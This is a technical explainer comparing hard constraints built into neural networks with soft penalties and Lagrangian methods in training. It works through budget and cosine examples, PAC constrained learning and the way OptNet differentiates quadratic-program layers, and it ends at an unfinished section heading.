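# Hard constraints built into neural networks compared with soft penalties in training

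## Two ways to make a network obey a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a list of prices, into an output, such as a label or a set of purchase amounts. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure called training sets from examples. In many uses, the output must also obey a rule. A robot's joints have limits, a fund cannot invest more than it holds, and a file that another program will read must have the right format. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the output will obey such rules. Engineers generally either penalize violations during training to discourage them, or build the system so that it cannot produce them.

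Training works through a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the one wanted. With N examples, each an input xᵢ and a target tᵢ, the aim is to find weights w that make the average loss small:

R(w) = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), tᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output. The usual method is gradient descent. A computer calculates the gradient of R, which is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way and repeats the process many times. Every component between the weights and the loss must therefore pass back a usable gradient. Gradient descent also lowers only the average loss, which can be low even when particular outputs are bad. Networks often break a rule by a small margin even on inputs that resemble the training data, as Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet*, and the risk is greatest where the correct answer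 barely meets the rule.

A constraint is the formal version of such a rule: an inequality g(y) ≤ 0 or an equality h(y) = 0 that the output y must meet. The feasible set is the set of all outputs that meet every constraint. Suppose a network outputs spending on two items, y₁ and y₂, from a budget of 1. The rule is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so g(y) = y₁ + y₂ − 1, and the feasible set is every point on or below the line y₁ + y₂ = 1. If the raw output for some input is r = (0.9, 0.5), then g(r) = 0.4 and r is infeasible, because it spends 1.4. Many other points are feasible, including (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and even (0, 0), which spends nothing. The difficulty is finding a feasible point that also spends the money well.

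The feasible set may change with the input. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, train a network to plan a vehicle's path under 200 inequalities that cover collisions, curvature and the spacing of waypoints. The feasible set changes with the arrangement of obstacles, and they have to assume that it is never empty, because no method of enforcement can produce a safe path if none exists.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recommend penalties for preferences, which a designer is willing to trade against performance, and constraints for requirements, which a solution must meet however well it performs otherwise. A wish for simpler plans is a preference, while a phone's memory limit is a requirement because a model that exceeds it can't ship. *Position* treats the choice between penalties and constraints as a conceptual one that comes before any choice of algorithm.

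### One output, an average, or a whole sequence

The budget rule applies to every single output. Other requirements apply to an average over data, and Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, write both kinds into one problem. In simplified form it reads:

minimize E[ℓ₀(f(x), t)]
subject to E[ℓ₁(f(x), t)] ≤ c₁
and ℓ₂(f(x), t) ≤ c₂ for almost every (x, t)

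E stands for the average over the data distribution, each ℓ measures a quantity of interest, and each c is a limit. "Almost every" means the exceptions have probability zero under that distribution. For example, a bank might test a loan model for fairness by changing each applicant's recorded gender and comparing the predictions before and after. It can require the change in prediction to be small on average or small for each applicant.

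The average version is much weaker. If the spending network spends 0.6 on half of its inputs and 1.4 on the other half, its average is exactly 1, so the averaged rule holds even though half of the plans overspend. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, warn that whole regions of the input space, which may correspond to particular users or operating conditions, can fail systematically even when the average is good. The problem is worse with several constraints, because each can hold on average even if no region meets all of them at once.

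Some requirements apply only to averages. Ramirez and colleagues use a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. No single prediction can break that rule. Forcing every prediction up to at least 70% would satisfy the average, but the classifier would then pick the same class every time. A component that handles one output at a time is therefore unsuitable for this kind of requirement.

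Requirements on sequences come up when a system acts repeatedly and each action changes the situation it faces next. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety requirement for a policy. A popular one limits the expected total cost of a run. Another limits the probability that the run ever enters an unsafe state. One of the strictest requires the cost to stay below its limit at every step with probability 1.

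Limiting the probability of ever being unsafe is different from limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps in unsafe states and the rest spend none, the probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A tight enough limit on the expectation therefore also limits the probability, but it rejects policies that the probability limit would accept. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the two formulations as related but not equivalent.

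Sequences bring a further difficulty, because a state can meet every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second has not hit anything, but no ordinary brake can stop it in time. The car would pass a check on its present state alone. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the states that meet all constraints now from the smaller set of states from which the policy will go on meeting them forever. To prevent the crash, a designer has to turn "never hit the wall" into a condition on the present action, such as a speed limit that tightens as the distance shrinks. The guarantee is then only as good as the model of the brakes used to set that limit.

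### Where a rule can act

The simplest way to impose a rule is to add a soft penalty to the loss, for example λ · max(0, g(y))², with a fixed weight λ. For r = (0.9, 0.5) the penalty is 0.16λ, and for any plan within the budget it is zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights so that its plans overspend less, as far as the rest of the loss allows. Lagrangian training replaces the fixed λ with a multiplier that rises while the constraint is violated and falls when it holds with room to spare. Both methods use the rule only to adjust the network's weights during training. Nothing checks the trained network's output on a new input, which is why *CG4AI* (2026), a framework for training under constraints, describes soft-constraint methods as unable to guarantee feasibility in use.

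A rule can also be built into the network's final layer. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes the general method, in which a network produces an unconstrained candidate and a fixed map then sends every candidate to a point in the feasible set. Min and Azizan point out that some familiar components already work this way. A sigmoid keeps a number between two bounds, and a softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A softmax would enforce the budget rule, but it would also require all the money to be spent, which the rule does not, so the choice of map can add unintended restrictions. More elaborate layers solve a small optimization problem for each input.

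Logical rules can also be built into a network's structure. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier with separate outputs for "shark" and "fish", which may label a picture a shark but not a fish. One of the systems it surveys predicts only the most specific labels and derives the broader ones from them, so whenever it labels a picture "shark" it also labels it "fish", even if the picture doesn't show a shark.

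A mask is the equivalent device when the output is a choice from a list. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) applies one to a policy that picks among 8,640 courses of action. The mask sets the probability of every uncertified option to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The policy then cannot pick an uncertified option, but a separate procedure has to produce the certified list, and the mask does not correct errors in that list. Constrained decoding applies the same idea to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The decoder, the program that picks each token, gives zero probability to any token that would break a formal rule.

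Finally, the rule can stay outside the model. A safety filter receives a controller's proposed action and replaces it with a nearby action judged safe. A shield works similarly, often by switching to a backup policy. An engineer can put a filter around a network that someone else trained. The drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that what the system does may not match what the network learned to output, especially when the corrections are large and frequent.

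These places can be combined. Wang and colleagues first train with penalties and then switch on their correction layer in a second stage, and Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a method that builds the same logical rules into both a top layer and the loss. The places differ in whether anything still enforces the rule after training. A layer, a constrained decoder or a filter is applied every time the network runs, while penalties and multipliers leave only their effect on the weights.

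### Two meanings of "hard"

Researchers usually call the second approach a "hard" constraint, and the word causes trouble, because they also use it for something else.

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, use "hard" in the sense of classical optimization, where it describes the training problem. They train a network to locate 17 joints of a human body in an image, with constraints on the relative positions of the joints. Their soft version adds squared violations to the average loss. Their hard version minimizes R(w) over the weights w, subject to the condition that the constraint functions equal zero on a chosen set of images. Even a perfect solution is guaranteed to meet the constraints only on those images, because nothing in the network's computation enforces them on new ones.

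Min and Azizan use the same word differently. Their final layer corrects the network's output, and under stated conditions on the constraints, the corrected output is feasible for every input and every setting of the weights. Even an untrained network with random weights would produce feasible answers, though they would be useless. The result also covers more inputs than "almost every" does in learning theory, where the phrase includes only inputs that the data distribution can produce.

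The term "hard constraint" can refer to both built-in rules and training penalties. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs*, Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca (2026) study networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, and they group three techniques as "hard-constraint" formulations. The first rescales the output into a known range, which it then cannot leave at run time. The second uses a penalty whose weight grows by a constant factor in each round of training, and the third combines such a growing penalty with multipliers. These two penalize violations more and more heavily during training, but they don't make violations impossible at run time.

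*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, a 2025 paper on physical systems, distinguishes constraints enforced in the deployed model from those enforced only during training. It calls the second kind "semi-hard" because the trained model has learned to satisfy the constraint but may fail to do so in use. It puts OptNet in this second group, which seems wrong as a general description. OptNet is a layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic program (a quadratic function to minimize under linear constraints), and a deployed network that keeps the layer solves the program again for each new input. The guarantee is lost only if an engineer removes the layer to save time, leaving a network that has merely learned to satisfy the constraint.

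A built-in constraint, strictly speaking, is one that the system's structure enforces on every run, whatever the learned weights. Not every layer called "hard" meets this standard. Min and Azizan sort earlier methods by whether the constraint always holds or holds only in the limit of many iterations. The layer in *DiffSlack* belongs to the second group. It corrects the output in steps until the remaining error is small enough or it runs out of steps. The layer's convergence analysis applies only near the feasible set, and if the steps run out first, the output can still break the rule.

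### The price of a guarantee

Practitioners may choose a soft penalty even when a hard constraint could guarantee that the network obeys the rule, for reasons of computation, trainability and flexibility.

Min and Azizan observe that there is generally no simple formula for the feasible point nearest to a raw output when there is more than one inequality. A computer must then search for that point for every input, both in training and in use. A penalty adds no computation when the finished network runs.

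The less obvious drawback of hard constraints is that they can make a network harder to train. Schneider and Kuhn point out that the usual projections send many different infeasible outputs to the same point on the boundary of the feasible set. If the raw output moves among those infeasible outputs, the final output and the loss do not change, so gradient descent gets no signal in that direction, a problem called gradient loss.

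Penalties are more flexible than built-in constraints because they need little more than a differentiable measure of violation. A built-in constraint needs a feasible set that a layer, a decoder or a filter can handle. Hoshisashi and colleagues find that their rescaling is effective for a quantity with a known range but generally impractical for a limit on how fast that quantity changes. A crude construction can also eliminate most of what the network could do. Min and Azizan give the extreme case of a model whose output must stay below 1 and which always returns the same constant. In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro thought modern systems were too large and opaque for embedding requirements in the model to be practical at all, so they turned to constrained training.

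Despite these drawbacks, a hard constraint, unlike a penalty, guarantees that an output that breaks the rule, such as (0.9, 0.5), never leaves the system. Whether that guarantee is worth the drawbacks depends on how large each one is and how fully the formal rule captures what its author wanted.

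## What theory says about penalties and Lagrangian training

Training can end at a point that satisfies a constraint exactly, even though nothing in the network enforces it. Whether it does depends on the formula that training minimizes, and researchers use "penalty" for two formulas that behave quite differently. Below, f is the quantity to minimize, g(y) ≤ 0 is the constraint, and c is a weight that the designer fixes before training.

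A fixed weighted sum adds the constraint function itself:

f(y) + c · g(y)

A classical penalty adds only the violation, either as it stands or squared:

f(y) + c · max(0, g(y))  or  f(y) + (c/2) · max(0, g(y))²

The Lagrangian has the same form as the weighted sum, with the multiplier λ ≥ 0 in place of the fixed weight:

f(y) + λ · g(y)

When the constraint holds, g(y) is negative, and making it more negative still lowers the constraint term in the weighted sum. The classical penalty is zero there, so it has no effect on y.

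### The budget example, solved

Suppose the aim in the budget example is to stay as close as possible to the raw plan r = (0.9, 0.5), which exceeds the budget of 1 by 0.4. Then f(y) = ½‖y − r‖². Suppose also, for simplicity, that the optimizer adjusts y directly rather than the weights of a network. The best feasible plan cuts both items by 0.2, to (0.7, 0.3). Each formula also cuts both items equally, so the total spending at its minimum is enough to describe the result:

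| Weight c | Weighted sum | Squared penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −18.60 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

With the squared penalty, total spending stays above 1 for every finite c. If the penalty cuts each item by t, the remaining violation is v = 0.4 − 2t and the formula becomes t² + (c/2)v². Setting the derivative to zero gives t = c·v, so v = 0.4/(1 + 2c), which is 0.13 at c = 1 and 0.019 at c = 10. Some violation remains because spending slightly more than the boundary point (0.7, 0.3) still brings y closer to r. The squared penalty has zero slope at that point, so it doesn't offset the gain. Nocedal and Wright (2006) prove for a single equality constraint that no smooth penalty can be exact unless f has zero gradient at the solution. The proof is in *Penalty and Augmented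 Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Numerical Optimization*.

The linear penalty has a kink at the boundary, where its slope jumps from 0 to c. It gives exactly the right plan for every c of at least 0.2. This threshold is the value of the multiplier at the solution: if the budget rose slightly, the best achievable f would fall by 0.2 per unit of extra budget. Nocedal and Wright state the general theorem that, under standard conditions, a local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the linear-penalty formula for every weight above the largest multiplier in absolute value.

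The weighted sum gives the right plan only at c = 0.2. The plan overspends at lower weights and underspends at higher ones, and the underspending grows without limit as c increases because this rule allows negative amounts. The right weight also changes with the input. For r = (0.6, 0.5) it is 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 would cut spending to 0.7, which is lower than the constraint requires. The weight on a linear penalty, by contrast, only has to exceed the largest multiplier across inputs.

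A large linear penalty has two drawbacks. The first is its kink at the constraint boundary, which can make gradient descent step back and forth across the limit. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes a plan that spends exactly 1 to 1.04, then down to 0.88, and three steps later the plan overspends again. The second is that nobody knows the multipliers before solving the problem. Some algorithms estimate them during the solve and adjust the weight to match, but *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) reports that none of the published adjustment schemes applies to the stochastic problems it studies.

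With a squared penalty, the natural response is to keep raising c, but this makes the problem badly conditioned. At c = 100, the loss curves 201 times as sharply in the direction that changes total spending as in the direction that moves money between the two items. Gradient descent then needs steps below about 0.01 to avoid diverging, and each step closes only 1% of the remaining gap in the flatter direction. Nocedal and Wright show that if a solver finds the global minimum for each of a series of ever larger penalty weights, those minima approach a true solution. Neural network training can guarantee only approximate local minima, and a series of these may instead converge to a point that breaks the constraint.

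Moderate weights can still be good enough, because the violation left by a squared penalty is roughly the multiplier divided by the weight c. The violation is therefore small whenever the multiplier is small, for example when the data already nearly obey the rule. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) uses this to explain why penalties often work well in statistical fitting, where under its conditions the estimated multipliers tend towards zero as the sample grows.

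### Letting the weight move

Lagrangian training looks for the right weight and the right output together, by solving

min over y, max over λ ≥ 0, of f(y) + λ · g(y)

If y breaks the rule, g(y) is positive and the inner maximum is infinite. If y obeys it, the best the maximizer can do is make the second term zero, which leaves f(y). The outer minimization therefore has the same answer as the constrained problem. The usual algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, alternates two updates:

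λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ · g(y))
y ← y − η₂ · (∇f(y) + λ · ∇g(y))

The step sizes η₁ and η₂ control how fast each part changes. In the budget example with η₁ = 0.1, the first update at r raises λ from 0 to 0.04, and the process settles at λ = 0.2 and y = (0.7, 0.3). Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weighted sum is the special case η₁ = 0, in which the multiplier stays at its starting value.

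### A problem that no fixed weight solves

The budget problem is convex: f is bowl-shaped and the feasible set has no dents. In convex problems some fixed weight always works, provided that multipliers exist at the solution, and the only difficulty is finding it. Neural network training is not convex, and Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable problem, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova, to show what can then go wrong:

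minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

On this interval cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, so the answer is the largest x that the constraint allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and cos x is about 0.87.

The weighted sum is cos x + c · sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. This includes the correct multiplier, which is 0.58 for ε = 0.5. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but has the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

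This counterexample doesn't apply to classical penalties, which Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude from their criticism. For ε = 0.5, the formula cos x + c · max(0, sin x − 0.5) is lowest at the correct answer for every c above about 1.73. The case against weighted sums is therefore much stronger than the case against penalties in general.

Plain gradient descent-ascent fails on the same problem. For any fixed λ the Lagrangian is also a hill, and at the correct multiplier the solution is at the top, so descent moves x away from it. If x increases, it violates the constraint, and λ grows until it drives x back past the solution. Then λ shrinks and x increases again. In the tests, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval, depending on ε. At π/2 the slope of sin x is zero, so a multiplier of any size has no effect there.

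### Damping the multiplier

The augmented Lagrangian method repairs this by adding a squared term to the Lagrangian. Where the constraint is active, the formula becomes

f(x) + λ · g(x) + (c/2) · g(x)²

For ε = 0.5, the Lagrangian's curvature at the answer is −1.15 and the squared term adds 0.75c. Once c exceeds 1.54, the total is positive and the answer is a local minimum instead of a maximum. Unlike in the squared penalty method, c doesn't have to grow without limit, because the multiplier provides a gradient at the boundary, where the squared term's gradient is zero. Nocedal and Wright illustrate the improvement by minimizing x₁ + x₂ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2, where the solution is (−1, −1). With c = 1, the squared penalty alone gives about (−1.1, −1.1). Adding a multiplier of −0.4, when the true value is −0.5, changes this to about (−1.02, −1.02).

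In deep learning, practitioners more often keep the ordinary Lagrangian and change how the multiplier moves. Proportional-integral (PI) control, a technique borrowed from engineering, adds a term for the latest change in the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ · g(xₜ) + ω · (g(xₜ) − g(xₜ₋₁)))

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and reduces the update to λ, so λ is less likely to overshoot. The method worked well in practice before anyone had proved that it converges. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) supplied a proof by showing that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method are essentially the same. For equality constraints, they produce identical sequences of x when ω = c and the starting values match. For inequalities, they can settle at the same set of points, and with enough damping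 these include every local solution that meets some standard regularity conditions. On the cosine problem, PI updates reached arcsin ε at every value of ε that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

The proof establishes only local convergence, so it covers runs that start close enough to a solution. The amount of damping needed depends on the solution itself, which is not known beforehand, and too much damping brings back the poor conditioning of large penalties. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the equivalence holds only with exactly one gradient step on the model per multiplier update. For several steps per update, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

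### How much tuning each method needs

Lagrangian training removes the penalty weight but adds a multiplier step size and perhaps a damping coefficient to tune. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is better because a badly chosen penalty weight changes the problem being solved, while a bad step size only leads to a poor solution of the intended problem.

They test this on the classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. The model is linear and the data are 400 two-dimensional points. They try 20 values between 0 and 100, each once as a fixed weight and once as a multiplier step size. None of the fixed weights gives an average of exactly 70%. The average is 54% at a weight of 1 and jumps to 75% at the next value, 2.15. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes give 70%. The other five, one of which is zero, are too small for the multiplier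 to grow enough in time. Accuracy is 84% when the multiplier reaches the target, against 74% for the fixed weight that comes closest to it.

According to a footnote, a finer sweep might well find a working weight between 1 and 2.15. That seems likely, since the multiplier settles at 1.83 in the successful runs. The test is therefore evidence that step sizes are easier to tune than weights, but it doesn't establish that no weight works. It also compares the Lagrangian only with a weighted sum. The theorem on exact penalties implies that, with a linear penalty on the violation alone, the penalized objective should have a local minimum at the constrained solution for any weight above about 1.83, and the grid contains six such values.

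In a second test, Ramirez and colleagues train a small network to recognize handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. They need seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty weight, two to bracket it and five to narrow it down. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needs only one run. The network they accept has 50.5% of its weights active, which is within their tolerance of one percentage point but strictly over the limit. Making the network sparser than required barely reduced training accuracy in this test. It was 99.97% with only 25% of the weights active, against 99.99% for the accepted network.

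The multipliers themselves lengthen a training run by only 5.2% on the probability task and 1.6% on the digit task, differences no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

Ramirez and colleagues accept several objections to their position. A fixed weight is simple to use and often adequate after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, particularly when each update estimates the violation from a small batch of examples, and the remedies have settings of their own. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. They reply to the last two objections that penalized training is just as noisy and non-convex and need not generalize any better, which is a fair defence of Lagrangian training against weighted sums.

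### Violations that come back

Even a correct formula can leave violations in practice, because classical penalties and multipliers both stop acting where the constraint holds. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) show how this affects penalties when two constraints compete. If an output meets the first constraint and breaks the second, only the second produces a gradient, and the step that repairs it can break the first. In theory, multipliers should avoid this, but Kervadec and colleagues note that several early studies of deep networks, including the 2017 pose-estimation study by Márquez-Neila and colleagues, got better results from simple squared penalties than from Lagrangian methods. Kervadec's group suspects that updating the multipliers interferes with the noisy gradient steps of ordinary training.

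Later reports were more favourable. In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) found large reductions in violations on problems from power grids and gas networks. Their framework can apply the multiplier to either g or max(0, g). With max(0, g), the multiplier can rise but never fall, so the method becomes a linear penalty with a growing weight.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, measured how often violations survive to the end of training. They fitted a small network to 100 noisy points from 100 random starts, under the rule that its curve must never slope downwards. Training enforced the rule at 200 positions, and the final check used 10,000. With a linear penalty, only 2 of the 100 runs ended without violations. A plain Lagrangian also had only 2 such runs, and its violations were larger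 and more widespread. The augmented Lagrangian had 73, as one would expect if damping matters. Most of the surviving violations were tiny. With the linear penalty, they covered 0.6% of the positions on average, and the steepest downward slope averaged 0.0003. During the last 500 rounds of training, violations disappeared and returned long after the fit to the data had settled.

Their own remedy trains a second network whose output cannot be negative and pulls the slope of the first network towards that output, even after the violations have gone. All 100 runs ended with no violations, but with some loss of accuracy. A network built so that it can only represent increasing functions also had no violations, and it fitted the data more closely than any of the other constrained methods. The built-in constraint was therefore the better choice here, but such architectures exist only for a few simple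 rules.

### New data from the same distribution

The results so far concern the training problem. Chamon and Ribeiro ask what a model that meets its constraints on the training data will do on new inputs from the same distribution. They extend a standard notion from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning, to problems with constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the learned model must satisfy three conditions:

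- Its average loss is at most ε above the best that any model in the family can achieve under the constraints.
- Each constraint on an average holds to within ε.
- Each constraint on individual inputs holds for all but a share ε of them.

Their first theorem says that any family of models that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, from a number of examples N of the same order:

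N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the family can fit. Halving ε takes four times as much data.

Even the third condition limits only an average. If each input scores 1 when the model breaks the rule on it and 0 otherwise, the share of violations is the average score. With ε = 0.01, a budget network that handles a million new inputs may overspend on about 10,000 of them. The theorem doesn't identify those inputs or bound the overspending on them, and it doesn't cover other distributions. Some violations also remained in an experiment by Chamon and Ribeiro, who trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with the constraint that reversing the person's recorded gender should barely change the output. The reversal changed about 8% of test predictions without the constraint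 and less than 1% with it.

The first theorem also assumes that the constrained training problem can be solved, which is hard for neural networks. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore turn to the dual problem, which reverses the order of the min-max. It minimizes the Lagrangian for each multiplier, then maximizes that minimum over the multipliers. In non-convex problems the two orders can give different answers. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the dual value is 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.87. Their second theorem shows that the difference is small when the losses are convex in the model's outputs and the network is flexible enough to approximate every function in a convex class. The remaining error then affects performance, not feasibility. The matching algorithm has to train the network almost to its optimum before every multiplier update. That can take too much computation to be practical,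 so in their experiments they alternate between updating the network and the multipliers, and they acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

Boero and colleagues find a further difficulty with constraints on individual inputs. They add to the earlier definition the requirement that the value reached in training must not look better than the constrained optimum. In their example, θ must be as close to 1 as possible but no larger than x for almost every input x between 0 and 1. Since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is θ = 0. A learner given N examples sets θ to the smallest x among them. This is around 1/N if all values are equally likely, but if small values are very rare, it may shrink only like 1/log N. For instance, if the probability of an input below x is e^(1 − 1/x), the smallest of a million examples is typically near 0.07. Only about one new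 input in a million then violates the constraint, but θ is still well above 0. With other distributions, θ approaches 0 even more slowly.

This happens because a few rare inputs determine the answer, and their multipliers become enormous. Boero and colleagues propose capping every multiplier at a value γ, which restores a bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They show that the cap corresponds to letting the model violate the constraint under a linear penalty with weight γ. A lower cap gives a tighter bound but allows larger violations on the rare, difficult inputs for which the designer may have wanted the constraint.

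## How an optimization problem becomes a network layer

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, give two reasons to train a network with the projection in place instead of attaching it after unconstrained training. First, some objectives have no optimum without their constraints. If the loss rewards spending and nothing limits it, the network's outputs grow without bound. Second, even when an unconstrained optimum exists, the feasible point nearest to it may be a poor choice. In one of their examples, the output may not exceed x, the objective is lowest at x + 2, and the best feasible output is x − 2. Projecting x + 2 gives x, which is worse than x − 2. A network trained with the projection in place can learn to output x − 2.

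Training a network through a projection requires the projection's gradient, even though there is usually no formula for the projected point. Amos and Kolter (2017) showed in *OptNet* how to compute this gradient for any convex quadratic program (QP).

### The layer and its optimality conditions

An OptNet layer outputs the solution y of this problem:

minimize ½ yᵀQy + qᵀy
subject to Ay = b and Gy ≤ h

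Q and q define the objective, A and b the equalities, and G and h the inequalities. Any of them can depend on the output of the previous layer. Running the layer means filling in these values and solving the program. The budget example has this form because ½‖y − r‖² equals ½yᵀy − rᵀy plus a constant. In that example, Q is the identity matrix, q = −r, G = (1, 1) and h = 1, and there are no equalities.

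The Lagrangian has one multiplier for each constraint, ν for the equalities and λ for the inequalities:

½ yᵀQy + qᵀy + νᵀ(Ay − b) + λᵀ(Gy − h)

At the solution, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions hold:

Qy + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
Ay = b
λᵢ · (Gy − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i
Gy ≤ h and λ ≥ 0

The first line requires the Lagrangian to have zero slope in y. The third line means that each inequality either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero. For convex problems, any point that meets all the conditions is optimal (Katyal, 2024, *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*).

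In the budget example, the top line gives y = r − λ · (1, 1). If λ were zero, y would be (0.9, 0.5), which sums to 1.4 and exceeds the budget of 1. The entries of y must therefore sum to exactly 1, so 1.4 − 2λ = 1. This gives λ = 0.2 and y = (0.7, 0.3).

### One linear system for all the gradients

If the data of the program change slightly, the solution and the multipliers must change so that the conditions still hold. Amos and Kolter therefore take the differential of each equation. When only q, b and h change, the result is

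Q dy + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −dq
λᵢ · (G dy)ᵢ + (Gy − h)ᵢ · dλᵢ = λᵢ · dhᵢ
A dy = db

These equations are linear in the unknown changes dy, dλ and dν, even though the solution itself has no simple formula. In the budget example they become

dy₁ + dλ = dr₁
dy₂ + dλ = dr₂
0.2 · (dy₁ + dy₂) = 0.2 · dh

Suppose the budget grows and r stays the same. The first two equations make dy₁ and dy₂ equal, and the third makes them add up to dh, so the plan shifts by (0.5, 0.5) per unit of extra budget. If r₁ rises instead, the first item gains half of the increase and the second loses the same amount. If r₁ and r₂ rise by the same amount, the plan doesn't change, which is the gradient loss that Schneider and Kuhn describe.

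Training doesn't need each of these derivatives separately. It needs to know how the loss ℓ depends on the layer's data, given the gradient ∂ℓ/∂y from later in the network. Amos and Kolter get this from one linear system, whose matrix is the transpose of the one above:

Q d_y + GᵀΛ d_λ + Aᵀd_ν = ∂ℓ/∂y
G d_y + diag(Gy − h) d_λ = 0
A d_y = 0

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers λ. The gradients follow by multiplication:

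∂ℓ/∂q = −d_y
∂ℓ/∂b = d_ν
∂ℓ/∂h = Λ d_λ
∂ℓ/∂G = −(Λ d_λ yᵀ + λ d_yᵀ)

Similar products give the gradients for Q and A. Suppose ∂ℓ/∂y = (0.3, 0.1) in the budget example, so spending more on either item raises the loss, and the first item raises it more. The system gives d_y = (0.1, −0.1) and d_λ = 1. The gradient for r is then (0.1, −0.1), so gradient descent lowers r₁ and raises r₂. The gradient for the budget is 0.2, which matches the direct calculation 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.1.

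The formula for ∂ℓ/∂G in the 2017 paper has an extra factor λ in its second term. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (Butler and Kwon, 2021) omits it. In the budget example, the loss changes by −0.16 per unit when the first item's price rises slightly from 1, which agrees with the 2021 formula, while the 2017 formula gives −0.144.

The loss also has gradients with respect to the constraint parameters A, b, G and h, so training can adjust the constraints themselves. Amos and Kolter used this to learn the rules of small Sudoku puzzles from solved examples, representing the rules as equality constraints.

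### Why the backward pass is nearly free

Amos and Kolter solve the program with an interior-point method. It starts from a rough guess and reduces the errors in the KKT conditions step by step, keeping each inequality's multiplier and slack positive. Each step requires solving a linear system. The computer factorizes the system's matrix into a product of triangular matrices, then finds the unknowns one at a time by substitution.

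The work of factorization grows as n³, because eliminating each of the n unknowns means updating up to n² entries of the matrix. Substitution takes only about n² operations. When the solver finishes, it has already factorized essentially the matrix that the backward pass needs, so computing the gradients takes only one more substitution, however long the solve took. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes a solver from November 2026 whose backward pass likewise takes the same amount of work after nine iterations as after ninety.

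The forward pass still takes cubic time, so doubling a problem's size multiplies the work by about eight. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at roughly 1,000 variables. They also wrote a solver that handles a batch of problems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

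The linear system has no unique solution when an inequality holds with equality but has a multiplier of zero. This happens in the budget example if the raw plan already spends exactly 1, because the budget equation becomes 0 = 0 and the matrix is singular. Amos and Kolter prove that the solution is differentiable for all but a measure-zero set of problem data, provided that Q is positive definite and the rows of A are linearly independent. For the exceptional points, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) gives an efficiently computed substitute for the derivative of a projection onto linear constraints, with a proof that it is valid for backpropagation.

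### From quadratic programs to convex programs

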